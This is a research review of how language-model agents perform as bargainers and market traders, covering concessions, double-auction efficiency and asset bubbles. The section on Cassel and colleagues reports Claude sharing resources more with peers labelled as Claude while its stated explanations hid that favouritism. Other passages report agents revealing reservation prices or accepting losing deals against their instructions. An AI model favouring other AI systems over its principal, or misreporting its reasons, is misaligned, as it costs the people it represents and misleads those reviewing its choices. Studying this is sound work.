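Competitive prices are harder to reach when traders care about their rivals. Suppose sellers 2 and 4 are about to sell at 7.50 in a posted-offer market, and seller 5 could take seller 4's sale by charging 7.40. Seller 5 would gain 2.40 and seller 4 would lose 3.50, so seller 5 holds back if he weights seller 4's profit at more than about 0.69 of his own. In a double auction, he can wait until both rivals have sold and then sell to buyer 7 for up to 7, which takes nothing from them in that period. He would pass up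 that sale only if he also cared about the prices his rivals get in later periods.

Accommodating traders have the least protection in one-to-one bargaining. The buyer has no rival seller's ask to accept and there is no common price, so the seller gains whatever the buyer concedes. An agent's habit of giving way therefore costs its principal the most in this setting, where it is also easiest to measure.

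## Do AI agents concede too much when they bargain?

When researchers set both traders' limits in one-to-one bargaining, they can measure exactly how much each side concedes. In several such experiments, AI sellers settled for little more than the lowest price they could accept. But some models hold out as long as people do, and the same model can concede in one negotiation and get the better deal in another.

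### Selling a house too cheaply

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, a task people had done in an earlier experiment. Each model played both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so a deal was worth $10,000 to the two of them together. Both knew the asking price of $240,000 and what similar homes had sold for, but neither knew the other's limit.

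| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the gain | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People split the gain from trade evenly, while sellers using two of the models typically got none of it. A seller who says early on that he would take $225,000 is unlikely to get more, yet sellers using three of the models often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions.

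The rigidity score describes the timing of concessions. Shah and colleagues fitted each trader's offers to an S-shaped curve,

offer = d + b × tanh(ax − c),

where x is the number of the turn, d is the centre of the trader's offers, b is half the distance they cover, a is how fast they change, and c sets when the change comes. The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| turns, and the rigidity score is the share of the negotiation that falls outside it. Human buyers scored 0.64 in negotiations of 5.6 turns, so they made most of their concessions in about two turns and barely moved in the rest. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers scored almost zero, which means they moved at a nearly constant pace throughout.

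Shah and colleagues see this flat curve as a sign of over-compliance. But the score leaves out b, so it doesn't measure how much a trader concedes. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers made offers centred on $225,000 and typically paid $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. They bargained well, or at least faced sellers who accepted that price. Although GPT-4o-mini's sellers were slightly more rigid than human sellers, they still typically sold at the lowest price they could accept.

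The same models could also favour the seller. Shah and colleagues rewrote the instructions in six ways, varying each side's time pressure and its alternatives to the deal. GPT-4.1-nano's typical price rose to between $233,800 and $235,000 in all six versions, even when the buyer was in the stronger position. When o4-mini played a buyer in the stronger position, the typical price was $235,000 if the instructions described the house and recent sales nearby, but $225,000 if they didn't. A fixed tendency to please the other side can't easily explain why leaving out this background moved the whole gain from the seller to the buyer.

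### Sellers who know what the buyer wants

An agent selling a car can concede on delivery, warranty or colour as well as price. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate ten such terms, with each agent's priorities drawn at random. In some conditions, they gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations under each condition, using Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1.

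When only the seller had such a list, the seller ended up worse off than when neither side had one, and the buyer ended up better off. This is surprising because the list ought to help whoever has it. For example, a seller who learns that the buyer badly wants an extended warranty, which costs the seller little, can offer it in exchange for a higher price.

In their written reasoning, informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities early and correctly, which rules out the explanation that they misunderstood the list. Cosentino and colleagues then checked how far each new offer moved towards what the agent thought the other side wanted, and how far it moved towards the agent's own top priorities. A good trade does both, but the agents moved towards the other side's wants without reliably moving towards their own priorities. Sellers were more accommodating than buyers overall.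 When only one side had the list, that side often got less in return for its concessions.

Cosentino and colleagues also made the agents plan each trade by naming, before every offer, something to give up and something to demand in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The first price mentioned predicted the outcome much better than the agents' priorities did.

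Sharing information slightly increased the total gain. On a scale where each side's ideal contract scores 1 and its worst scores 0, the two sides' combined score rose from 1.096 when neither had a list to 1.148 when both did. But sharing mostly shifted gains from sellers to buyers.

### Different models, roles and opening offers

Not all AI agents are soft sellers. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models bargain over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 120 games in each role, 20 against each of the six models, including itself. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but did poorly as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, while GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both.

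When Ríos and colleagues had models bargain with copies of themselves, sellers earned more than buyers if the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost was small, but less if it was large. Buyers began to earn more than sellers at a gap of about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. Ríos and colleagues suggest that Gemini values an item more highly when it is selling.

A simpler explanation may be that the sellers, who always made the first offer, tended to choose round numbers. In another set of games, their costs ranged from 20 to 40 and buyers' values from 60 to 80, but many sellers opened at 50 whatever their cost. Every buyer could accept that price at once and gain at least 10. A seller that opens at a round number will get a smaller share of the surplus as the buyer's value rises, even if it isn't trying to be generous. Opening offers were strongly correlated with final prices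 in these games, at about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada et al., 2026) varied the opening offer directly. Three older Gemini models bought a camera when the seller opened at $550, when the seller opened at $520, and when the buyer opened. The table shows the average price each model paid.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
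|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

All three buyers paid less when the seller opened with a lower price. Two of them did even better by making the first offer themselves, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse, so going first helps only if the first offer is a good one.

Some agents seem confused rather than generous. In one of Oh and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini offered $480 as a buyer, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and returned to $480 before agreeing to a deal. People rarely withdraw a concession like this. The seller already knew the buyer was willing to pay $480, so the lower offers achieved nothing.

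The largest of these studies, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models. In each, a supplier and a retailer bargained over a quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost the supplier $30 to make and sold in the shop for $60. Only the retailer knew whether demand was likely to be high or low. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds and were instructed to reject any deal that would lose them money. The table shows the buyer's share of the gain when each model bargained with itself.

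| Provider | Average buyer's share | Range across its three models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38–42% |
| Google | 50% | 44–54% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 70% | 53–91% |

Alibaba's Qwen conceded readily as a seller, while OpenAI's models did not. When the strongest models from different providers bargained with each other, Google's took 67% of the gain from trade as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's took only 27% as a seller. Alibaba's model was about as good as the others at finding worthwhile deals, so its poor results as a seller don't reflect a general lack of ability.

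GPT-4o-mini took part in both this experiment and the house sale. As the seller, it typically got none of the gain from the house sale but about 60% of the gain from the supply contract. Its tendency to concede is therefore not a fixed trait of the model or of the seller's role.

Other researchers also disagree about whether buying or selling is harder for AI agents. Hasija and Castillo, whose work Liang and Xu review, found that AI buyers outperformed AI suppliers, whereas Xia and colleagues reported that models struggle as buyers. In December 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The announcement did not identify the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

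### Trading people's own belongings

In Project Deal, the classified-ads market among Anthropic's staff, agents traded real items that people wanted to sell. Claude first interviewed the 69 participants about their belongings, their price limits and how they wanted their agents to behave. The agents then bargained without further human input. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

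Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If the two effects are additive, an Opus seller would get about $5 more from a Haiku buyer than a Haiku seller would get from an Opus buyer, a quarter of the average price of $20.05. A Haiku agent sold a folding bike for $38, and in another run an Opus agent sold it to the same person for $65.

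These estimates may be too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities. They also show only that Haiku got worse prices than Opus. We can't tell whether either model conceded too much, because nobody set each item's value and cost, as experimenters do in the laboratory.

The people whose agents did worse mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had bought and sold for them.

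Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to start with very low offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, which wasn't significant either. With only 69 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Anthropic notes that its result is somewhat at odds with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompts affected how well their agents did.

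Liang and Xu's agents responded strongly to another kind of instruction. Their prompts stated how much each side lost with every round of delay, and these numbers accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the gain. An agent told that it loses little by waiting has a reason to refuse a poor offer, which it doesn't get from an instruction to be tough that changes its manner. That may be why the stated losses mattered so much more, although the experiments differed in many other ways.

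A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), looked at how well agents understood what their principals wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked briefly to Claude about their tastes. Their agents then tried to get them a book they would enjoy. Each person ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

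The agents traded well given the information they had, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about the people they represented. An agent that gets a good price on a book the buyer won't read wastes more of her money than one that overpays by a dollar for a book she loves. Anthropic also re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

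### Why would an agent give way?

Training for helpfulness is an obvious possible explanation, since the agent is also talking to the other side in a negotiation. Shah and colleagues suggest that such training may be why o4-mini relied on building rapport when a firmer approach might have worked better. This is still conjecture. Researchers could test it by having the same model bargain before and after its helpfulness training, which none of these experiments did.

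Helpfulness training also can't explain the whole pattern. All these commercial models are supposed to be helpful, but in Liang and Xu's experiment OpenAI's sellers kept 60% of the gain while Qwen's kept 30%. A more specific explanation is that models learn to treat the buyer as a customer whom the seller serves. That would explain the soft sellers in the house and car sales, but not Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which was a strong seller and a weak buyer.

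Another possibility is that models copy the polite language of the text they learned from. Two experiments compared negotiations in ordinary language with ones in which agents could exchange only offers. In the house sale, removing the conversation changed the typical price by no more than $500 for any model. In Liang and Xu's experiment, removing it had larger effects, but their direction varied by model. GPT-5-mini's buyers raised their share from 41.9% to 51.3%, while two of Google's models shifted towards sellers. Agents can therefore concede without polite conversation. They might still have learned what to offer from human examples, but the people who negotiated over the house settled in the middle, so copying them would not produce a price of $225,000.

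Weak strategy is a better-supported explanation. Cosentino and colleagues' agents had information about what the other side wanted but didn't use it to their own advantage. Oh and colleagues improved their buyers through feedback on their bargaining and further training, which suggests that at least some of the weakness is a lack of skill. In Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices as both buyer and seller.

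But the car sale doesn't show whether the agents lack skill or wish to please. A seller who learns that the buyer wants a warranty and gives it to her for nothing may not see the chance to ask for more, or may not want to take it. The agents did no better when they had to name a demand before each offer, so they probably weren't just forgetting to ask. Researchers could test the two explanations by having the same agents advise a seller without negotiating themselves. If the agents recommended good trades as advisers but failed to make them when facing the buyer, a wish to please would be the more likely cause.

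Agents may also care about each other. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five models treated other AI agents in seven work settings. In one, an agent had booked all the computing time it needed, and then a second agent arrived and couldn't work unless the first gave some up. Across the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as if it cared about the other agent's welfare 38% of the time, and the other four models did so 27–32%.

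The most relevant result for trading comes from a procurement task in which Claude could give resources to a peer. Cassel and colleagues varied the peer's actual model and its label independently. Claude gave resources to the peer 51% of the time when it was GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5. The label had a significant effect and the actual model did not. A general habit of being helpful would not obviously produce such a large difference.

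Claude seldom mentioned a peer's label when it explained its choices. It usually said that sharing was efficient when the peer was labelled as Claude, and that it had to focus on its own task when the peer was not. It rated the abilities of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 about equally. A principal who read these explanations would not learn that the agent favoured its own kind.

Even so, Cassel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the models care about each other. The behaviour could come from general helpfulness, from an assumption that agents with the same name share the same goals, or from imitation of human manners. Not every model favours its own family, as Grok treated other copies of Grok worse than it treated other models. Sharing resources with a colleague also differs from bargaining over a price. All the agents in Project Deal were versions of Claude, yet Opus sellers got an average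 of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The items may have differed, but these averages give no sign that Opus conceded more to Haiku, the weaker model.

Researchers could test this cause in a price negotiation by changing only the label on the other agent. They could also vary how much that agent complains. In one of Cassel and colleagues' tests, Claude stuck to its own task when a peer showed little or moderate distress, but almost always stopped to help when the distress was high. If that carries over to bargaining, an agent could get a better price by telling a hard-luck story. One participant in Project Deal had asked for an agent that talked like a weary cowboy, and that agent pleaded for a low price when it bought the folding bike. The Opus seller came down from $75 to $65, though ordinary haggling might have produced the same concession.

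### Who loses when an agent gives way?

A seller whose AI agent accepts $225,000 for the house gets $5,000 less than a human seller typically would. The buyer gains that $5,000, so no surplus is lost. The agent has served the seller badly, but it hasn't distorted the market price. With one buyer and one seller, every price from $225,000 to $235,000 is competitive, because at each of them one house is for sale and one person wants to buy it.

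Liang and Xu found the same separation on a larger scale. Their agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, but the division of that surplus ranged from fairly even to very lopsided. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, realised 98.7%. Liang and Xu report that Kirshner and colleagues found AI agents more inclined than people to reach agreement, which increases efficiency but may make the division more unequal.

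Conceding sooner can preserve surplus if delay shrinks the gains from a deal. When each extra round cut both sides' gains by 10%, Liang and Xu's agents kept 74.7% of the possible surplus, compared with 97.5% for ideally rational bargainers. Most of the loss came from delay, and the strongest models took the most rounds on average. Liang and Xu regard this setup as a stress test rather than a forecast, because a round between AI agents takes seconds.

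Accepting a loss is a more serious problem than accepting a small profit. The weakest models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although their instructions forbade it, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. The weakest models also realised only 91.0% of the surplus, while the strongest realised 98.9%. Automatically blocking loss-making deals would not stop an agent from settling for one dollar of profit every time.

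Opening with round numbers could also harm a market by hiding which sellers have low costs. Random traders' offers reflect their limits, so buyers tend to end up with low-cost sellers. But if sellers with costs of 20 and 40 both ask for 50, a buyer can't tell which has the lower cost, and the lower-cost seller makes the sale only by luck.

When several pairs trade, lopsided deals can also move prices away from the competitive level. Suppose the right traders in the eight-trader market are already paired: buyer 10 with seller 2, buyer 8 with seller 4, and buyer 7 with seller 5. The table applies the average division for each of Liang and Xu's providers, and then the most lopsided division.

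| Buyer's share of each gain | Prices | Average price | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (OpenAI) | 6.80, 6.40, 6.20 | 6.47 | 9 |
| 50% (Google) | 6.00, 6.00, 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 70% (Qwen) | 4.40, 5.20, 5.60 | 5.07 | 18 |
| 91% (one Qwen model) | 2.72, 4.36, 5.18 | 4.09 | 36 |

Efficiency is 100% in every row. In the first two rows, all prices fall within the competitive range of 5 to 7, so a modest bias towards sellers doesn't make prices uncompetitive. In the third row, seller 2 accepts 4.40, although buyers 8 and 7 would each pay more if they had to. An open auction would let the seller see their bids, but to get a higher price it would still have to wait for a better bid instead of taking the first that covered its cost.

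## What prices do language models reach in a continuous double auction?

In a continuous double auction, everyone can see the best offers on both sides, so a seller doesn't have to accept a poor price just because he doesn't know what other buyers would pay. Some language models use this information to hold out for better prices, and can do so for so long that the market closes with half of the efficient trades unmade.

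Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, ran Smith's first market with a separate ChatGPT-4 chat session for each of the 22 traders. A trade took place whenever a bid met an ask, and new offers didn't have to improve on the best one. The average prices over five periods were $2.04, $2.20, $2.11, $2.12 and $2.02, and five or six units traded in each period.

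Jia and Yuan concluded that the market did not converge, because their coefficient of convergence rose from 4.17 to 20.00 before falling to 2.67. But in every period, that coefficient equals the gap in cents between the average price and $2.00, to within a cent. Smith's alpha also reflects how much individual prices vary, so the two aren't comparable. We can say only that GPT-4's average prices were never far from the competitive level and showed no steady trend.

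### The same market with newer models

Struski and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 22 traders in a market ran on the same model and traded for five rounds. As in Smith's market, the competitive price was $2.00, at which six units could be traded. Each round had up to 300 turns, and on each turn a randomly chosen trader saw the best bid, the best ask and the history of offers. Traders were told to maximise profit by buying at the lowest possible price or selling at the highest.

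The table shows averages over ten runs with each model.

| Model | Round | Trades | Average price | Alpha | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 | 5.5 | 2.33 | 27.6 | 79% |
| | 2 | 5.7 | 2.29 | 18.2 | 86% |
| | 3 | 5.7 | 2.20 | 12.6 | 89% |
| | 4 | 5.8 | 2.19 | 13.6 | 89% |
| | 5 | 6.2 | 2.13 | 11.7 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.00 | 20.1 | 47% |
| | 2 | 3.8 | 1.87 | 22.1 | 59% |
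| | 3 | 3.0 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 56% |
| | 4 | 2.2 | 2.13 | 18.8 | 36% |
| | 5 | 3.5 | 1.82 | 15.6 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 5.4 | 1.94 | 24.7 | 83% |
| | 2 | 4.6 | 2.26 | 20.6 | 70% |
| | 3 | 3.9 | 2.18 | 25.7 | 66% |
| | 4 | 3.3 | 2.26 | 20.9 | 58% |
| | 5 | 4.1 | 2.24 | 28.1 | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini converged roughly as human traders do. Its alpha in the last round was about the same as that of Smith's students in their first round, and the students later reached 3.5. Gemini's markets became less efficient after the first round. GPT-5.4's average price in the first round was exactly $2.00, but individual prices varied widely and the market lost more than half of the surplus.

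### How a market of patient traders stalls

A round typically opens with an offer that would give the trader making it a good margin. Other traders then improve on it by one cent, the smallest step that puts them in front. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, closing the gap takes about a hundred such steps, a third of the round. Some turns also go to traders who can't improve on the best offer without risking a loss, such as a buyer who values the good at $1.25.

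Any trader could end the wait by crossing the spread to accept a profitable offer from the other side. A buyer with a value of $3.25 who takes an ask of $2.50 earns 75 cents immediately. Gemini's agents crossed at an average spread of about 50 cents, and GPT-5.4 mini's buyers at about 25 cents. GPT-5.4's agents and GPT-5.4 mini's sellers mostly waited until the spread had almost vanished. As a result, GPT-5.4's markets averaged only three trades per round.

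Missing trades account for only part of the loss. If the three trades had been between the three strongest buyers and the three strongest sellers, efficiency would have been 80%. It averaged 53%, close to the 50% expected from choosing three buyers and three sellers at random from the six on each side who should trade.

One-cent steps may explain why the strongest traders had so little advantage. Buyers with values of $3.25 and $2.25 both bid a cent more than the best bid, so you can't tell from their bids who has more to gain. You can tell more from random traders' bids. In a longer round, the order of trades might not matter much, since the strong traders would still get to trade.

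Gemini was more willing to cross the spread, which led to more trades, but its prices were even more scattered. If the best bid is $1.75 and the best ask is $2.25, a trader who crosses will trade at one of those prices, 25 cents from the competitive price of $2.00. If every trade happened that way, alpha would be 12.5.

Struski and colleagues could read the reasoning of only one model, Gemini. Its agents used words like "strategic", "position" and "maximize" more often when making one-cent improvements, and words like "immediate", "secure" and "guarantee" more often when crossing the spread. This fits a trader who first seeks profit and later worries about missing a trade. But Struski and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect what drives the decision.

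### Yielding at the start, stubborn at the end

GPT-5.4's agents conceded far more in their opening offers. Once one side had made the experiment's first offer, almost every agent on the other side opened at exactly its reservation price.

Suppose a seller starts by asking for $3.00, and a buyer who values the unit at $2.50 bids $2.50. She could have bid $1.50 and raised her offer later, but now she gains nothing if a seller accepts. Any seller with a cost below $2.50 could take her bid at once and get well over the competitive price. If the sellers instead keep undercutting each other by a cent, they use fifty more turns to reach her bid, and she still pays $2.50.

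This model can therefore seem accommodating in its opening decisions, when it responds to a first offer, but seem like a hard bargainer in its closing decisions, when it is reluctant to cross the spread. Its average price could also be misleading. Because either side may open, an average near $2.00 could combine markets that favoured buyers with markets that favoured sellers.

GPT-5.4 mini partly reversed the pattern. In some runs, the side that moved first opened at its reservation price and the other side tried to make a profit. The model also treated buying and selling differently. More than 90% of its sellers' improvements were one cent, while nearly 40% of its buyers' were larger than 25 cents. Supply and demand in this market are mirror images, so the difference must come from the model.

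The buyers' bigger concessions probably helped the market to trade and may also explain why the average price stayed above $2.00. In the last round, buyers paid 13 cents too much per trade on about six trades, which moved about 80 cents to sellers. In the house and car sales, sellers gave too much away.

### Would a different set-up change the result?

The limit of 300 turns is the most obvious weakness. Struski and colleagues accept that a longer round might have produced more trades with GPT-5.4, but they argue that speed matters too, because a slow market is inefficient until it reaches equilibrium. That argument is stronger for a market with a real deadline than for a software market, where a few hundred extra turns may matter little. Their results show that GPT-5.4 trades slowly, but not whether it would eventually reach equilibrium.

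The agents also had little basis for deciding when to settle. Their instructions mentioned a cap on orders without giving its size, though from the second round on the agents could have worked it out from the numbered history of offers. The instructions didn't explain how to weigh a higher profit against the risk of missing a trade, and the phrase "lowest possible price" may have encouraged the agents to wait. Changing this wording would be an easy way to test whether the agents hold out because of the model or the prompt.

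The evidence is also limited to three models, ten runs each, and one set of values and costs. Cliff and Bruten's criticism of Gode and Sunder implies that even random traders should average about $2.00 here, because supply and demand are symmetric. A market with four identical sellers, or one where supply suddenly changed, would be a harder test of whether the models can find a price.

The smaller GPT model's advantage may depend on the auction's rules. In Chupilkin's version of the double auction, each agent could accept an offer, post one or pass only once per period, so it could not approach a deal gradually. GPT-5 realised 89.1% of the surplus and GPT-5 mini 80.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 realised 81.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 35.2%. These results come from older models in a different market, but they don't support the idea that smaller models are generally better traders.

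Newer models can also miss profitable trades. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran a sealed auction with three buyers and three sellers, each making one offer. A program sorted and paired the offers, as in a call market. In one condition, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact limits.

| Model | Efficiency, ranks known | Efficiency, exact limits known |
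|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Giving traders exact information about each other's values and costs made these markets less efficient. Sellers on all ten models tested set their asks further above their costs, and buyers on nine of them bid further below their values. For example, a buyer with a value of 8 might see that a seller's cost is 4 and bid 5, while the seller sees the buyer's value and asks for 7. They don't trade, so they lose a surplus of 4. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the offers still ranked buyers by value and sellers by cost almost perfectly. If traders had been paired in that order and every profitable pair had traded, efficiency would have been above 99%.

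Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model that both teams tested. It scored 97% in the sealed auction, so it can make offers that lead to the right trades. Its agents there had a rough idea of how they compared with other traders, which Struski and colleagues' agents did not. But the sealed auction was harder in one respect, because traders who asked for too much couldn't revise their offers.

### Do language models do better than random traders?

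The best language model in Struski and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 mini, realised at most 91% of the surplus, which is less than random traders usually achieve. Gode and Sunder's random traders, which couldn't trade at a loss, realised at least 97% in all five of their markets, and those that Niu and co-authors simulated realised 95.7%. GPT-5.4 mini's prices look better, with an alpha that fell to 11.7, compared with 15.6 for Niu's random traders. The model also improved from round to round, which random traders can't do because they have no memory.

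These comparisons are loose because the rules differed. Gode and Sunder's software stopped traders from trading at a loss, whereas Struski and colleagues only told their agents not to. Gode and Sunder also gave some traders several units and cancelled all standing offers after each trade. The cancellation rule made a large difference to the random traders in LiCalzi and co-authors' simulations.

Struski and colleagues did not test random traders in their market, which would have been the fairest comparison. Random traders might do well there. If a buyer with a value of $3.25 bids at random between zero and that value, each bid has a 23% chance of meeting an ask of $2.50. She would need about four attempts on average, while a buyer and seller who move a cent at a time may need dozens. Her carelessness about price would speed up trading, but it would also scatter prices.

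When the rules are the same for everyone, language models can beat random bidding. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated repeated double auctions in which households trade electricity, and compared a language model with random bidders and with a simple learning program that usually repeats its most successful price but sometimes tries another. The language model traded more electricity than either in the early rounds because it didn't have to try out bad prices first. It also coped better than the learning program when conditions changed.

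Language models aren't always worse than chance in a double auction. GPT-5.4's specific problem was that it waited for another cent when it could have taken a good price.

### Do prices track a value that everyone can calculate?

Experiments with financial assets test something different from Smith's market, where nobody can work out the competitive price from their own card. In an asset market, the experimenter tells everyone what a share pays, so each trader can calculate its fundamental value, which is what the future payments are worth today. But traders may pay more than this value if they expect to resell the share for even more later.

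In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), twenty copies of a model traded shares with each other in a call market for 30 periods. Each share paid a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 per period with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. Since 14 in cash earns 0.70 per period, the same as the average dividend, a share was always worth 14. Henning and colleagues also ran 19 markets with people.

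They report the average squared difference between the price and 14. The table gives the square root of that average, which is easier to read as a typical error.

| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People (average price) | 20.7 |

Every model traded much closer to 14 than people did, although not always for good reasons. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before correcting, which Henning and colleagues suggest may reflect a poor grasp of the task. They also ran three markets that mixed all six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but a bubble formed in the third.

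Results were less reassuring in *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), which tested a broader sample of fourteen models in a 20-period version of this market. On average, prices rose above 14 and later fell back. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B priced the share almost exactly right. With GPT-4o mini and the older Llama 3.1 70B, the typical pricing error was over 10. Agents tended to expect recent price rises to continue and traded on those expectations. Prompts that discouraged such habits significantly reduced the bubbles, so a model's stability depends partly on its instructions.

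Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, removed trading altogether. Six agents forecast the price of an asset and earned more for accurate forecasts, and a formula set the price:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts the fundamental value of 60, but about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so an inflated forecast nearly comes true. Five of the fifteen models tested produced bubbles in at least some runs, with prices above 300 for three periods or more. With three other models, prices stayed at or very near 60.

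Mixing models made the outcome unpredictable. In markets with six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five copies of a bubble-prone Qwen model, it stopped forecasting 60 and began predicting what the others would do. It earned more than GPT-5 mini in the same position, and it made the price swings larger. Because traders profited from predicting each other correctly, seeking profit pushed the price further from its fundamental value.

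Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a more stabilising effect. They simulated a market in which a formula raised the price when traders bought more than they sold. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the language models saw a noisy estimate of it. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price tracked the true value more closely.

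More cautious trading left larger errors. When language models made up the whole market, the average error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value, and Sonnet the smallest. With only three models, this pattern is only suggestive. The random traders were also a weak benchmark, because their orders were unrelated to the asset's value.

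The improvement disappeared when Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time. Language models corrected the price well when they trusted the estimate, but their mistakes didn't cancel out when the same commentary misled them all. Traders in Smith's market are less vulnerable to this, because each has a private value or cost that doesn't depend on what anyone says about the market.

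## Do the same models reach better outcomes under different rules?

Gemini 2.5 Flash realised barely a third of the surplus in Chupilkin's double auction but all of it in his call market, with the same values and costs. Comparisons like this are the most direct way to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the traders, because only the rules change.

### One market, five sets of rules

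Chupilkin's four buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and his four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome has three trades and a surplus of 120. The third trade adds only 5, so a market without it can still realise 96% of the maximum. Each agent was given its own value or cost and the history of earlier periods, and the software corrected or discarded any offer that would have lost money. Four models each played ten markets of five periods under every set of rules. The table shows the percentage of the maximum surplus they realised.

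| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 | 2.42 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 1.52 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 | 1.91 |

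The call market was the best institution for three of the four models. Its agents only had to name a price, and the program did the sorting. For Gemini to get a perfect score, the buyer with a value of 70 and the seller with a cost of 65 must have traded in every period, so the margins they asked for can't have added up to more than 5. Offers so close to the limit cost a trader money in haggling, but in a call market they secure every worthwhile trade, as they did for the traders who conceded everything.

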